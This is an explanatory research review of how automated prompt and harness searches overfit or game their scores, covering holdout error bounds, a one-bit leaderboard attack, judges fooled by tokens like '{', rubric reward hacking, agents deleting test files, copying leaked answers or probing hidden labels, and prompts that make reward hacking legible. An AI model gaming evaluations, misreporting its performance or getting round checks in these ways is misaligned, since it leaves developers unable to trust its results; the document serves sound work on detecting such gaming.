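The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A similar problem could arise if several supposedly independent harness searches share a holdout and their results go to the same developer.

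*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a version that returns only one bit per submission, indicating whether it improved on the best so far. With 5,000 validation cases, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the paper's formula gives a 95% margin of error of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 100 cases instead of 5,000, the margins are 17 and 33 points.

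### Counting the bits of feedback

All of these methods limit how much the search can learn about the cases. Gallego proves a general bound of this kind in *Gaming Without an Attacker*. Suppose the cases are a random sample of size $N$, scores have a range of $B$ (1 for accuracy), and the proposer receives $k$ bits of feedback about the cases during the whole search. With confidence $1-\beta$, the true score of every candidate tested is no more than

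$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

below its measured score.

The proof counts the candidates that could have arisen. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a candidate chosen before anyone draws the cases scores more than $r$ above its true average to at most $e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$. The proposer's next candidate depends on the feedback so far, but $k$ bits of feedback allow at most $2^k$ complete histories. Counting the starting candidate and those tested along the way, there are at most $2^{k+1}$ possible candidates. This set is fixed before anyone draws the cases, so the chance that any candidate in it scores more than $r$ above its true average is at most $2^{k+1}e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$. Setting this equal to $\beta$ and solving for $r$ gives the formula, which holds regardless of the proposer's skill or intentions.

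Gallego applies the bound to ten rounds on three cases, where the only feedback is whether each new candidate beat the old one. With $k = 10$, $N = 3$ and $\beta = 0.05$,

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{11 \times 0.693 + 3.00}{6}} \approx 1.33B$$

The margin is larger than the whole range of possible scores, so the measured score is no guarantee of the true one. Reducing the margin to $0.1B$ takes about 530 cases. The searches in the GPU experiment returned the exact speed in each setting, and if each speed counts as 64 bits, the same margin takes about 67,000 cases. A proposer can learn less than 64 bits from a noisy timing, but the bound has to allow for all of them.

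The setup in Ursekar and colleagues' benchmark is much more typical of agents. For the document questions, the proposer can request 100 aggregate scores on 98 validation cases. If each answer is either right or wrong, there are 99 possible scores, or about 6.6 bits per request. The bound gives a margin of about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each request returned only one bit, the margin would still be 0.61. The same formula gives a margin of about 0.14 for the 99 holdout cases, which are scored once at the end. If the proposer could also read the traces of the validation cases, the number of bits would be far higher.

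### An attack that uses one bit per round

A proposer can come close to the bound. Gallego proves that a simple attack reaches the same rate, up to a constant, with one-bit answers.

Suppose half of all questions have an even number of characters, but by chance 28 of the 48 questions in a validation set do. A harness that solves every even-length question and no odd-length ones has a true accuracy of 0.50 but scores 28/48, or 0.58. The proposer can find out which group is larger with a single comparison between this harness and one that solves half of each group.

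The full attack sorts the cases into $m$ equally common groups and arranges the groups in pairs. For each pair, the proposer tests a candidate that does better on one group and worse on the other, and asks whether it beats a neutral reference. After $m/2$ comparisons, it writes a final candidate that does well on the larger group in every pair. The gains and losses cancel over the whole population of tasks, so the true score hasn't changed. If the candidate can shift its score by $\sigma$ in either direction on each group, its expected measured score rises by at least

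$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}$$

With 48 cases, 12 groups and the largest possible shift, six comparisons guarantee a gain of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In Gallego's simulations, the gain was about 14 points.

The attack needs a program that can detect which group a case belongs to and change its performance accordingly. A harness can easily detect the group by counting the characters in a question. Changing performance is harder, because a harness can force a failure but can't guarantee success on a difficult task. It could still favour some groups by giving them more turns or attempts. The GPU kernels met both conditions, since they read the setting as an input and had fast code for some values and slow code for others.

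### Settings that nobody can guess

If the test setting comes from a short public list, a program can include a branch for every item. For example, a cryptographic kernel's modulus (the number its arithmetic wraps around at) might be 3,329, 12,289 or 8,380,417, the values in published standards, so a few branches cover nearly all the likely tests.

Now suppose that the test setting is a problem size drawn from about 100,000 possible values. A program with 100 branches for particular sizes has about one chance in a thousand of including the right one. If no value has a probability above $\mu$, and a program can name at most $L$ values, Gallego shows that the expected inflation is at most

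$$2\sigma L\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{N}}$$

With 2,048 cases, 128 named values and $\mu$ of about one in 100,000, this limit is $0.018\sigma$. When the program can cover the whole list, the attack achieves about $0.14\sigma$ in simulation. The limit assumes that the list of values was fixed before anyone drew the cases. A proposer that can read the search cases could name their exact values instead, but a freshly drawn test setting would almost certainly not be among them.

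Unusual values also help in practice. Two hidden grid sizes in the GPU experiment, 192 and 1,536, exposed kernels with fast paths for powers of two. A hidden size of 512 might have missed these kernels because it is itself a power of two.

Drawing a secret, unpredictable setting from a large range defeats programs that branch on exact values, but not those that branch on broad categories. A branch for "sizes above 50,000", for example, covers half the range. In one of Gallego's simulations with 25,600 possible values, branching on individual values achieved almost nothing, while dividing the range into equal groups restored nearly the full attack.

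### Do the worst cases happen in practice?

Researchers have reused some machine learning test sets for years without the damage that the theory allows. Bertran and colleagues cite a study that built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over. Another study compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds that overfitting to the validation data did no harm in about 60% of automatic searches over the settings of learning algorithms.

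Test set size is part of the explanation. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that machine learning test sets usually have at least ten thousand cases. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last are in effect following the Ladder.

Bertran and colleagues tested a third explanation, that successful strategies are too simple to contain much information about the validation cases. They had Claude agents develop machine learning models on eight datasets. Seven of the validation sets had at least 5,000 cases, and the eighth had five million tokens of text. Validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout. A second agent then received the training data and a description of the strategy in at most 32 tokens, but not the code or the validation set. It matched the first agent at 38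 of 41 points where the first had improved its score. One-bit feedback worked as well as exact scores.

But when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs", the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score at 38 of 102 points. Short descriptions reproduced none of those 38 gains and failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. Ordinary instructions and restricted access therefore seem to prevent much overfitting, though this experiment changed several conditions at once.

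These results are only partly reassuring for agent optimisers, because they often choose between candidates on a few dozen or a few hundred cases. An optimised prompt can also run to a full page, which can hold many more facts about particular cases than 32 tokens can.

The excess in Hu and Tang's searches was far below the worst case. Each round had five possible outcomes, since the search kept one of four rewrites or none. Over 20 rounds, the counting argument gives a 95% margin of about 26 points with 256 questions and over 100 points with 16. The average excess was 1 to 5 points with 256 questions and 13 to 20 points with 16. An average should be smaller than a worst-case margin, but the size of the gap suggests that these proposers extracted far less from the feedback than an ideal attacker could. Even so, the average excess with 16 questions was large enough to make the score almost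 useless for judging a modest improvement.

### Getting a usable final score

Stricter rules for accepting changes may not solve this problem. *PACE* (2026) uses a statistical test that limits the chance of accepting a false improvement at each decision, but not over a whole search. Hu and Tang point out that this per-decision limit fails when a search picks the best of several candidates before testing it, or reuses the same questions. They tried other rules in complete searches. One rule, which chose the winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half, ended 1.6 points below keeping the highest scorer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

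A small set of unused questions gave a more accurate estimate of the gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 unused questions, which added a tenth to the cost of a search with 16 selection questions. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Detecting a gain of a few points would still take a few hundred questions.

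Developers can use the same data to choose among several finalists and to compute the final score by splitting it repeatedly. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) freeze a shortlist after the search and split a separate set of cases many times. In each split, one part determines how much weight each finalist gets and the other part scores the result. The average score estimates how well this way of choosing will perform on new cases. The single harness that the developer deploys may score differently.

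The strictest approach is to use the holdout once. In *SoL-Pi* (2026), which searches for harness changes that save tokens, the holdout is available only after the candidate is frozen. If the candidate fails, the developers reject it and do no further optimisation. A team that starts a new search after such a failure has learned one bit about the holdout, which widens the margin given by the formula above. With 99 cases, the margin grows from about 14 points before any feedback to about 23 points after ten pass-or-fail answers.

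## What kinds of gaming pass a held-out test?

An unused holdout gives a fair estimate of how a harness will score on new cases, but it can't show whether the score measures the right thing, because the same judge, test suite or formula marks those cases too. For example, the keyword score for Hermes skills would still favour short outputs on new tasks, however many were used.

### What fresh cases remove

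The score of a harness $H$ during a search has three parts:

$$\hat{S}(H) = Q(H) + b(H) + \ell(H)$$

Here $Q(H)$ is true quality, as before. The metric error $b(H)$ is how far the metric overrates the harness on tasks in general, and the selection luck $\ell(H)$ is the extra score on the search cases, whether from chance or from overfitting. An unused holdout removes $\ell$, apart from ordinary sampling noise, but it doesn't change $b$. Here is an example:

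| Harness | True quality | Metric error | Selection luck | Validation score | Holdout score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Optimised | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The holdout correctly removes the four points of luck. It still shows a gain of 0.15, although quality fell by 0.05. The difference arises because metric error rose by 0.20.

A judge that is equally generous to every candidate still ranks them correctly. The harm comes when the search keeps edits that increase the judge's error. Akhbari calls this harm the "overfitting tax" and expects it to grow with the number of candidates that the search ranks. The name is a little misleading, since testing on new cases of the same kind would reveal ordinary overfitting but not this problem.

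### Biases of model judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes prompt optimisation for agents that review contracts. The agent had to explain why a clause broke the rules, and a model judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge favoured certain terms, so the optimiser instructed the agent to open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. Test suites of this kind had at most 19 cases, so the percentages are rough. Wahi suggests that a holdout catches gross cases of this problem. That seems wrong here, because the same judge would favour the same terms in explanations about new contracts.

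The code around a judge can have the same effect. In another of Wahi's searches, an optimiser rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder, and the judge's replies no longer contained ratings. The scoring code silently recorded a 3 whenever it couldn't find a rating. A constant 3 happened to be slightly closer to the expert ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search chose the broken version. A constant 3 would probably have done about as well on new software.

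Larger experiments come from reinforcement learning. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini marking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 prompts from a different benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the answers. Both scores rose until about step 240. By step 600, the score from Sonnet had fallen from 31.2% to about 28%, while the score from GPT-4o mini had climbed to 72%. Anyone who relied on GPT-4o mini's scores would have chosen the final model over the better one from step 240, even though every test prompt was new.

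A fixed difference between the judges can't explain why one score rose while the other fell. Sonnet's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the answers from late in training suggest that quality did decline. They consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in a parallel experiment on science questions, every late answer reached the length limit. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step raised Sonnet's late scores by 2 points on medicine and 7 on science, but the scores still fell from their peaks.

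### Nonsense that judges accept

Some exploits are much cruder. Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges accepted trivial outputs as correct up to 80% of the time, even with the right answer available for comparison. A flaw like this matters only if the search finds it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one a model will exploit first from

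$$\text{exposure} = \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is how often the model produces a given trick before training, and FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

A small model trained on maths problems in 36 main runs with seven judges. A separate program checked its answers on 100 evaluation problems, without affecting the training. In 12 runs, the model learned to give worthless answers that the judge accepted, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". The first trick to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only 6.

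The judge that graded ordinary answers more accurately was not always harder to exploit. One judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The judge it was built from graded 93.3% correctly, and the model exploited it in one run of three, so validation on ordinary answers would have favoured the judge that was exploited more often. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

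Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the untrained model contained one of these tricks, so Lyu and colleagues planted examples in its earlier training data. Without those examples, no trick spread within 300 steps. A prompt search may need less help, because one sentence in a prompt can make the executor use a trick in every answer. But the proposer would first have to find the trick, and the experiment did not include prompt searches.

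### Errors about one answer and errors about a kind

Fresh cases do expose some of a judge's mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using rewards from various judges. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the gap shrank to 3 points, as a gap due to selection luck would, because the students had mostly memorised individual wrong answers that the judge happened to reward.

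When a judge was wrong about a whole kind of question, the mistake carried over to questions outside the training set. One judge, set to a strict threshold, rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama 3.1 8B then answered "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 questions about such capitals that it had previously got right, none of which had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right answer to 94% of the questions it had refused.

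An average score can hide this even when the marking is correct. With a more lenient threshold on two of the judges, Llama scored 81 to 82 out of 100 on new questions, about the same as the 82 it scored with their default settings. Yet it refused to answer 42% of the questions about former capitals it knew when one judge was used, and 38% when the other was used. Separate scores for each kind of question would show the loss, but only if someone picks the right kinds and has enough questions of each.

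### A second metric that the search never saw

If a second metric has its own error $b'$, the gain it shows is the change in quality plus the change in $b'$. Suppose $b'$ is 0.02 for the baseline in the example above and 0.04 for the optimised harness. The second metric then falls from 0.62 to 0.59 and shows the loss. If the errors are 0.05 and 0.15, it rises from 0.65 to 0.70 and appears to confirm an improvement. The second metric therefore needs errors that don't grow with the same edits.

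Using a judge from another company may not achieve this. Yue and Vance compared judges from four laboratories. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges still led the two students to refuse to answer about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they knew. These judges were fairly small open models, so the overlap in errors may differ among stronger ones.

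Judges can also share a bad rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had a panel of three leading models check the training judge on new prompts. When GPT-4o mini was the medical training judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria it had newly accepted early in training and 65% of those it had newly accepted later. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

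But the panel's choice between the original model and the one trained with the stronger judge depended on the rubric. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, and the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded what an answer included, and very little penalised errors or padding. The judgements without a rubric are also only a proxy. A doctor might want more detail than the judges favoured, though the lower marks for accuracy are harder to dismiss.

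Not every search guided by a judge ends this way. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 both to guide a prompt search and to score the results, and its prompts scored 0.18 points higher than a rival method's on a five-point scale. Four judges from other model families then scored the same saved outputs, and the lead ranged from 0.09 to 0.20 points. This is good evidence that the method beats its rival, but weaker evidence that neither gamed the judge, because the rival also used a model judge and any inflation common to both would cancel out.

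Re-scoring saved outputs is relatively cheap because it needs no new rollouts. But Yang, Guo and colleagues paid at least 20 times as much per token for their second judge, so they used it only at intervals. A developer could use an expensive judge only on the baseline and a few finalists. The search must not use the second metric, or later candidates can exploit its errors too.

### Human labels on a fixed sample

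People can mark outputs from the baseline and the optimised harness on the same tasks, without knowing which harness produced which. With 100 right-or-wrong labels per harness, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about seven points. That is too large to establish the five-point loss in the example, but the measured change should be near −5 points, almost three standard errors below the 15-point gain on the holdout. Even a sample this small can therefore cast serious doubt on the reported gain.

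A random sample may contain too few rare faults to show how well a judge detects them. In an example from Jarmak, 20 of every 1,000 outputs are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defective outputs, so missing one changes the judge's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Labelling equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective outputs, such as 40 of each, gives steadier rates. The developers must then reweight the results to match normal use, and they need some way to find enough defective outputs.

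*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how web pages get cited in AI answers, recommends validating each of a judge's measures on a stratified human sample and keeping one measure that needs no judge, such as whether people click on a citation.

The labels can be wrong too. In one of Wahi's projects, faulty code turned some reviewers' findings of a violation into "no violation". The optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from the prompt to match the labels. People can also easily overfit a judge by tuning it on a fixed sample. One judge exactly matched the reference ratings on 80% of the 15 software projects used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

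### Shortcuts that also work on the holdout

Some shortcuts exploit a real pattern in the data, so they also work on a holdout from the same source. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. On the maths task, which was to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, the agents found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. On the coding task, they grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Neither trick needed the weak model's labels, even though the research was about learning from those labels.

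The shortcuts also worked on test problems chosen to differ from the search data, such as maths competition questions and harder coding tasks. Akhbari classes this as a failure of contamination checks, because a solution built on the shortcut fits both sets. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets. They applied two methods found on chat data to maths and coding without changing the methods' components. One worked on both, while the other failed on coding. But each new dataset takes work to build, and a method may fail on it because it doesn't suit the subject, not because it relied on a shortcut.

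Software tests have a similar weakness. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and held back up to ten tests for each. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, Claude Code running Sonnet 4 wrote six partial solutions that passed all the visible tests. One such strategy is to solve small inputs properly and return 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually right. Three of the six also passed every held-out test. No solution that copied in the expected answers passed them all, which suggests that held-out tests are better at catching memorised answers than rules that are usually right. Separate tests written to cover the neglected inputs could catch such rules, if their author can anticipate the shortcut.

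### Leaked answers and predictable settings

A holdout is also useless if the agent can find the answers. Some of Wahi's agents could read files that contained earlier results, including the expected answers. They scored 100% (47 out of 47) on one set of contract questions, compared with 68.1% without the files and their tools. One faulty case in the set required the agent to flag a full stop as a serious violation, so passing it was strong evidence of copying.

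Wahi now includes an impossible case like this, called a canary, in each set of tests. A canary takes little effort to write and can reveal leaks nobody anticipated. But it reveals nothing if the leak covers only other cases, or if an agent that has found the answers deliberately fails the canary.

Agents can infer held-out answers from the score itself. Wen and colleagues kept the labels on a separate server, but their agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. The agents changed the prediction for one uncertain example at a time and kept whichever answer gave the higher score. Limiting submissions prevented such gaming only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

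A test also leaks if the proposer knows or can guess its setting, as in Gallego's GPU experiment. Developers can instead draw an unusual setting at random after the search ends, but each such test needs a reliable reference answer for the new setting and is fully unpredictable only once. They also have to decide whether a failure on an odd setting matters to anyone who will use the program.

### Speed and side effects

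Correctness tests don't check what else a program does. A holdout that checked only correctness would have passed 14 of Gallego's 16 kernels whose gains did not transfer. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, Gemini deleted the test file after solving some of the problems. Its solutions were correct, so the test results did not reveal the deletion, but a simple check for changed files did.

Model judges can miss side effects even when they read the code. One of Wahi's judges gave a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the service reserved memory in a busy loop without ever releasing it and would eventually crash. An expert gave it 1. The judge also called another program's error handling "defensive" when the program silently discarded every error. Rules that capped the score for memory leaks did not improve the judge's overall agreement with the reference ratings. Making the judge write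 its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

Direct measurements of running time, memory use and changed files are more reliable and usually easy to make. But they cover only the effects someone chose to measure, and a slow memory leak may appear only in a test that runs for hours.

### Deployment that differs from every test

Wen and colleagues also tried one of their agents' best methods on Anthropic's production training system. In the search, the method had recovered 78% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. In production, it improved the held-out result by half a point, which was within the noise. The strong score on the research test set was therefore a poor guide to the benefit in production. This doesn't mean the original result was wrong, because they suspect that they adapted the method badly.

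Developers can reduce this risk by using several kinds of test outside the search. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used agents to find training methods that reduce faults such as deception. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in open-ended audits of the model's behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic notes that such audits are only proxies for behaviour in real use, and that nobody had tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

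The most direct check is to give the old and new harnesses random shares of real requests and compare the outcomes. This is slow, and any failures affect real users. Detecting rare harm also takes a lot of data. If serious errors rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 requests, each harness needs about 12,000 requests before the expected difference equals two standard errors. Some outcomes, such as user ratings, are also proxies.

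### Which checks detect which failures

| Failure | Does a holdout detect it? | What else would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky winner, or overfitting to the search cases | Yes, if it is unused and large enough | A repeat on more new cases |
| Special code for the measured settings | Only if the holdout uses settings the proposer didn't know or guess | Unusual settings drawn after the search |
| Wording or format that the judge overrates | No, if the same judge marks it | A different kind of metric, or human labels |
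| Padding or errors that the rubric ignores | No, if it uses the same rubric | Judging without the rubric, or human labels |
| Scoring code that mishandles bad output | Usually not | Counting unreadable outputs as failures, and reading a sample |
| Loss of one kind of case | Often not, if it reports only an average | Separate scores for each kind |
| A shortcut in the data | No, if the holdout contains the same pattern | New datasets from other sources |
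| Leaked answers | No, if the leak includes the holdout | A canary case, or a rerun without access to the files |
| Slower code or harmful side effects | Only if the score includes them | Direct measurement of time, memory and changed files |
| Different conditions in real use | No | A trial on real requests |

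## Can people find the gaming by reading the optimised prompt?

Unlike most of the checks described so far, reading the winning prompt requires no new cases, labels or measurements. The executor's weights stay fixed during a prompt search, so anything the search has taught the agent, including any way of gaming the score, must be in the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested whether the prompt states the gaming plainly enough for a reader to find it.

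### Three scores with a known flaw

They ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed fitness scores. The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the proposers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For comparison, they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same scores with reinforcement learning.

The first task uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. Half of the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The score rewards the hinted answer on those questions and the correct answer on the rest. The six kinds of hint include a black square beside one option and fake answer-checking code.

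In the second task, simulated users ask about delusional ideas, such as whether the new streetlights are watching them. Notes on past conversations show whether the user follows AI advice blindly or checks it. The score measures how fully the response agrees with trusting users, but for sceptical users it measures five qualities, such as empathy and offering a more realistic explanation.

In the third task, the executor must link two words through a chain in which each pair of neighbours appears together in a set phrase, such as "fast food". It must then list reasons why each link might be invalid. A model judge reads the whole response before deciding whether the links are valid, so reporting faults may lose the executor points.

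Biddulph and Carroll also defined a "true reward" for each task, as a measure of true quality.

| Task | What counts as gaming | What the true reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | Giving the hinted wrong answer | Correct answers only |
| Trusting users | Agreeing with a trusting user's delusion | The five qualities for every user, with a penalty for agreement |
| Word chains | Giving no unqualified self-criticism | The chain, judged without the commentary, and genuine self-criticism, in equal parts |

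They then took the held-out examples on which a model had gamed the score. For GEPA, they asked GPT-5 whether the prompt stated the trick, and for the trained models, whether the reasoning before the response stated it. Two people checked 120 of the model judges' decisions. They agreed with the judges 88% of the time and with each other 93% of the time.

### Prompts compared with reasoning

The highest-scoring prompts were rarely subtle. The prompt for the fake checking code told the executor to select the code's answer "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy". The one for trusting users divided people into believers and sceptics, and told the executor never to express doubt to a believer. The one for word chains told the executor to call every link valid and never "express doubt about your own answer".

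| Task | Proxy | True reward | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions (fake checking code) | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| Trusting users | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

In all three tasks, the trick appeared more often in prompts that caused frequent gaming than in the reasoning of trained models that gamed at similar rates. The gap was widest on word chains, where the trick appeared in about 1% of cases in the trained models' reasoning and 93% in the prompts that caused similar rates of gaming. Most of these prompts came from searches that had asked for such tricks.

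The size of the gap depends partly on the judge. On the trusting-user task, GPT-5 found the trick in 45% of the reasoning from models that gamed the score at least 80% of the time. Biddulph and Carroll had Claude Opus 5 repeat part of the judging, and estimate that the figure would be about 75% by its standard. The two judges disagreed on 18% of the reasoning they read but only 4% of the prompts. Reasoning is often ambiguous, while a prompt consists of instructions, which leave less room for interpretation. In one case, the model wrote that the user believed the answer was A and that it needed to understand why, then answered A without giving the user's belief as its reason.

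Prompts also take less work to check than reasoning, because the same prompt applies to every response. A reader has to check reasoning one response at a time and may never see the rare input that triggers the bad behaviour.

The experiment favoured prompts in one respect. Biddulph and Carroll chose tricks that a model can carry out without reasoning, so the trained models didn't need to write them down. They expect prompts to be only about as informative as reasoning for complicated exploits in programming tasks, which often do show up in reasoning.

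### The effect of asking for exploits

In three of the four versions of the search, Biddulph and Carroll told the proposer to write reward-hacking strategies into the prompt, because the proposers seemed reluctant to suggest them on their own. They also told it that the setting was simulated and that a successful exploit would help people fix the score.

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, reports stronger resistance, with leading models refusing almost every direct request to find and exploit weaknesses in its evaluation. To provoke cheating, the researchers instead withheld the access key for the model that the new agent was supposed to run on.

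The result could be circular, since a proposer told to write down exploits will write them down. It isn't circular on the hinted questions, because ordinary GEPA prompts stated the trick about as often as the others. The other two tasks provide much less evidence, because only one of the nine ordinary searches on each reached a gaming rate above 60%. On word chains, the prompts from that search stated the trick in 32% of cases.

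The 32% is more relevant than the 93% to a developer worried about accidental gaming, although it comes from a single search. The 32% may also be too low, because when Opus 5 judged 63 word-chain prompts, it found the trick in 14 that GPT-5 had passed.

### Removing the gaming instructions

A developer who finds such an instruction can delete it, which isn't possible with a habit stored in a model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll gave Gemini 3 Pro each optimised prompt and a description of the trick, and told it to remove whatever encouraged the trick and keep the rest. On all three tasks, the proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and the executor gamed the score less often.

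They also tried a generic description, which defined hacking as exploiting a flaw in how the response is evaluated. This worked about as well as the specific description on the first two tasks, but not on word chains:

| Word-chain prompts | True reward | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| As optimised | 0.39 | 47% |
| After removal, with the trick described | 0.49 | 25% |
| After removal, with the generic description | 0.41 | 43% |

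With the generic description, Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". A reader who doesn't know that every user asks for a critique would probably take this for a harmless formatting rule. In the main results, GPT-5 also had a description of the trick when it searched the prompts. The experiments therefore show that prompts usually contain the evidence, but not that a reader who doesn't know what to look for will recognise it.

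One of the published examples seems to contain a second exploit that nobody was looking for. After the removal, a word-chain prompt still includes advice to join two unrelated words through "the", as in "aircraft", "the", "completion", and it describes ordinary phrases like "the car" as "acceptable and high-scoring". The task requires set phrases whose meaning goes beyond the individual words, so this advice probably exploits a lenient judge. A person who knew the task could quickly spot this by reading the prompt, but the true reward may not expose it, because the same judge marks the chain there too.

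The edited prompts are also only as good as the true reward. One tells the executor to answer metaphysical and spiritual questions by saying it is sorry the user feels this way, that there is no scientific evidence, and that the user should consider seeing a therapist. This fits the five qualities, but many people who ask such questions would find it insulting. Biddulph and Carroll say they chose the five qualities as a stand-in and that maximising them would be undesirable in practice.

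### Shortening the prompt

Long prompts are harder to check because many of their instructions have no effect on the score. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini divide a prompt into small pieces and propose sets of pieces to delete, five sets per round for 20 rounds. Each round, they gave it the scores of all earlier versions of the prompt. The method returns the versions that no other version beats on both length and score.

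The best prompt for the fake checking code shrank from 742 characters to 208, and its score fell from 0.90 to 0.87. The word-chain prompt shrank from 1,787 characters to 663 and scored slightly higher. The trusting-user prompt shrank by a little under half, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.76.

Shortening a prompt rarely deleted the sentence that reveals the trick while leaving the behaviour intact. On every task, prompts could lose more than half their length and keep at least 95% of their score, and the judge still found the trick as often as before.

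The method can take up to about 10,000 rollouts (100 versions, each tested on 100 validation cases), ten times the 1,000 allowed for the search that produced the prompt. It also keeps whatever raises the proxy score and is likely to delete any sentence that protects true quality without affecting that score. The short version is therefore better for finding out what the search learned than for use in a product.

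### What a prompt can leave out

A prompt doesn't need to tell the executor to do what it already does. In an early version of the word-chain task, the user asked for an assessment with a "ruthlessly critical eye". The executor rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so discouraging self-criticism would have done little to raise the score. Biddulph and Carroll had to make the request more forceful before the trick appeared in the prompts. Testing whether a score encourages gaming may therefore require starting with a model that doesn't already game it, as Biddulph (2026) notes in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a post about an earlier version of the study.

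Some prompts encouraged gaming indirectly. One described the executor as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the executor then copied the script's answer more often. Another recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the executor to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Most of these phrases were left over from prompts that Gemini had already edited. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would probably notice that they look odd. That is plausible for the mention of a grading script, but the advice about vocabulary would be easier to miss.

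The opposite error also occurs, when a prompt tells the executor to game the score and it doesn't comply. In one version of the hinted questions, the hint is a wrong answer that the assistant appears to have given earlier. The optimised prompts told the executor to repeat that answer, but the user's message said not to rely on the previous response, and the executor often obeyed the user. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted that sentence from the user's message, one prompt's score rose from 0.69 to 0.87. An instruction like this could have no effect until a developer switches to an executor that follows it more strictly. The study tested only one executor, so its results don't show how often that would happen.

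### Reading harness code

Biddulph and Carroll expect similar benefits when the search rewrites code, but they did not test this. The best evidence comes from Gallego's GPU programs. Gallego recommends an automatic text search for branches that test the value of a setting. This takes seconds and finds every explicit fingerprint before anyone runs the program on new settings. Going by the published descriptions, such a search would flag roughly half of the 14 harmful failures. It would also flag some good programs that handle several settings equally well, so each match needs checking.

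Other faults are almost impossible to see by reading the code. The lookup table that slowed one program down in the unseen setting was correct code with no suspicious branch. Another program had a wrong constant that was off by five in a number of about nine billion. To find such faults, somebody has to run the code under conditions that the search never measured.

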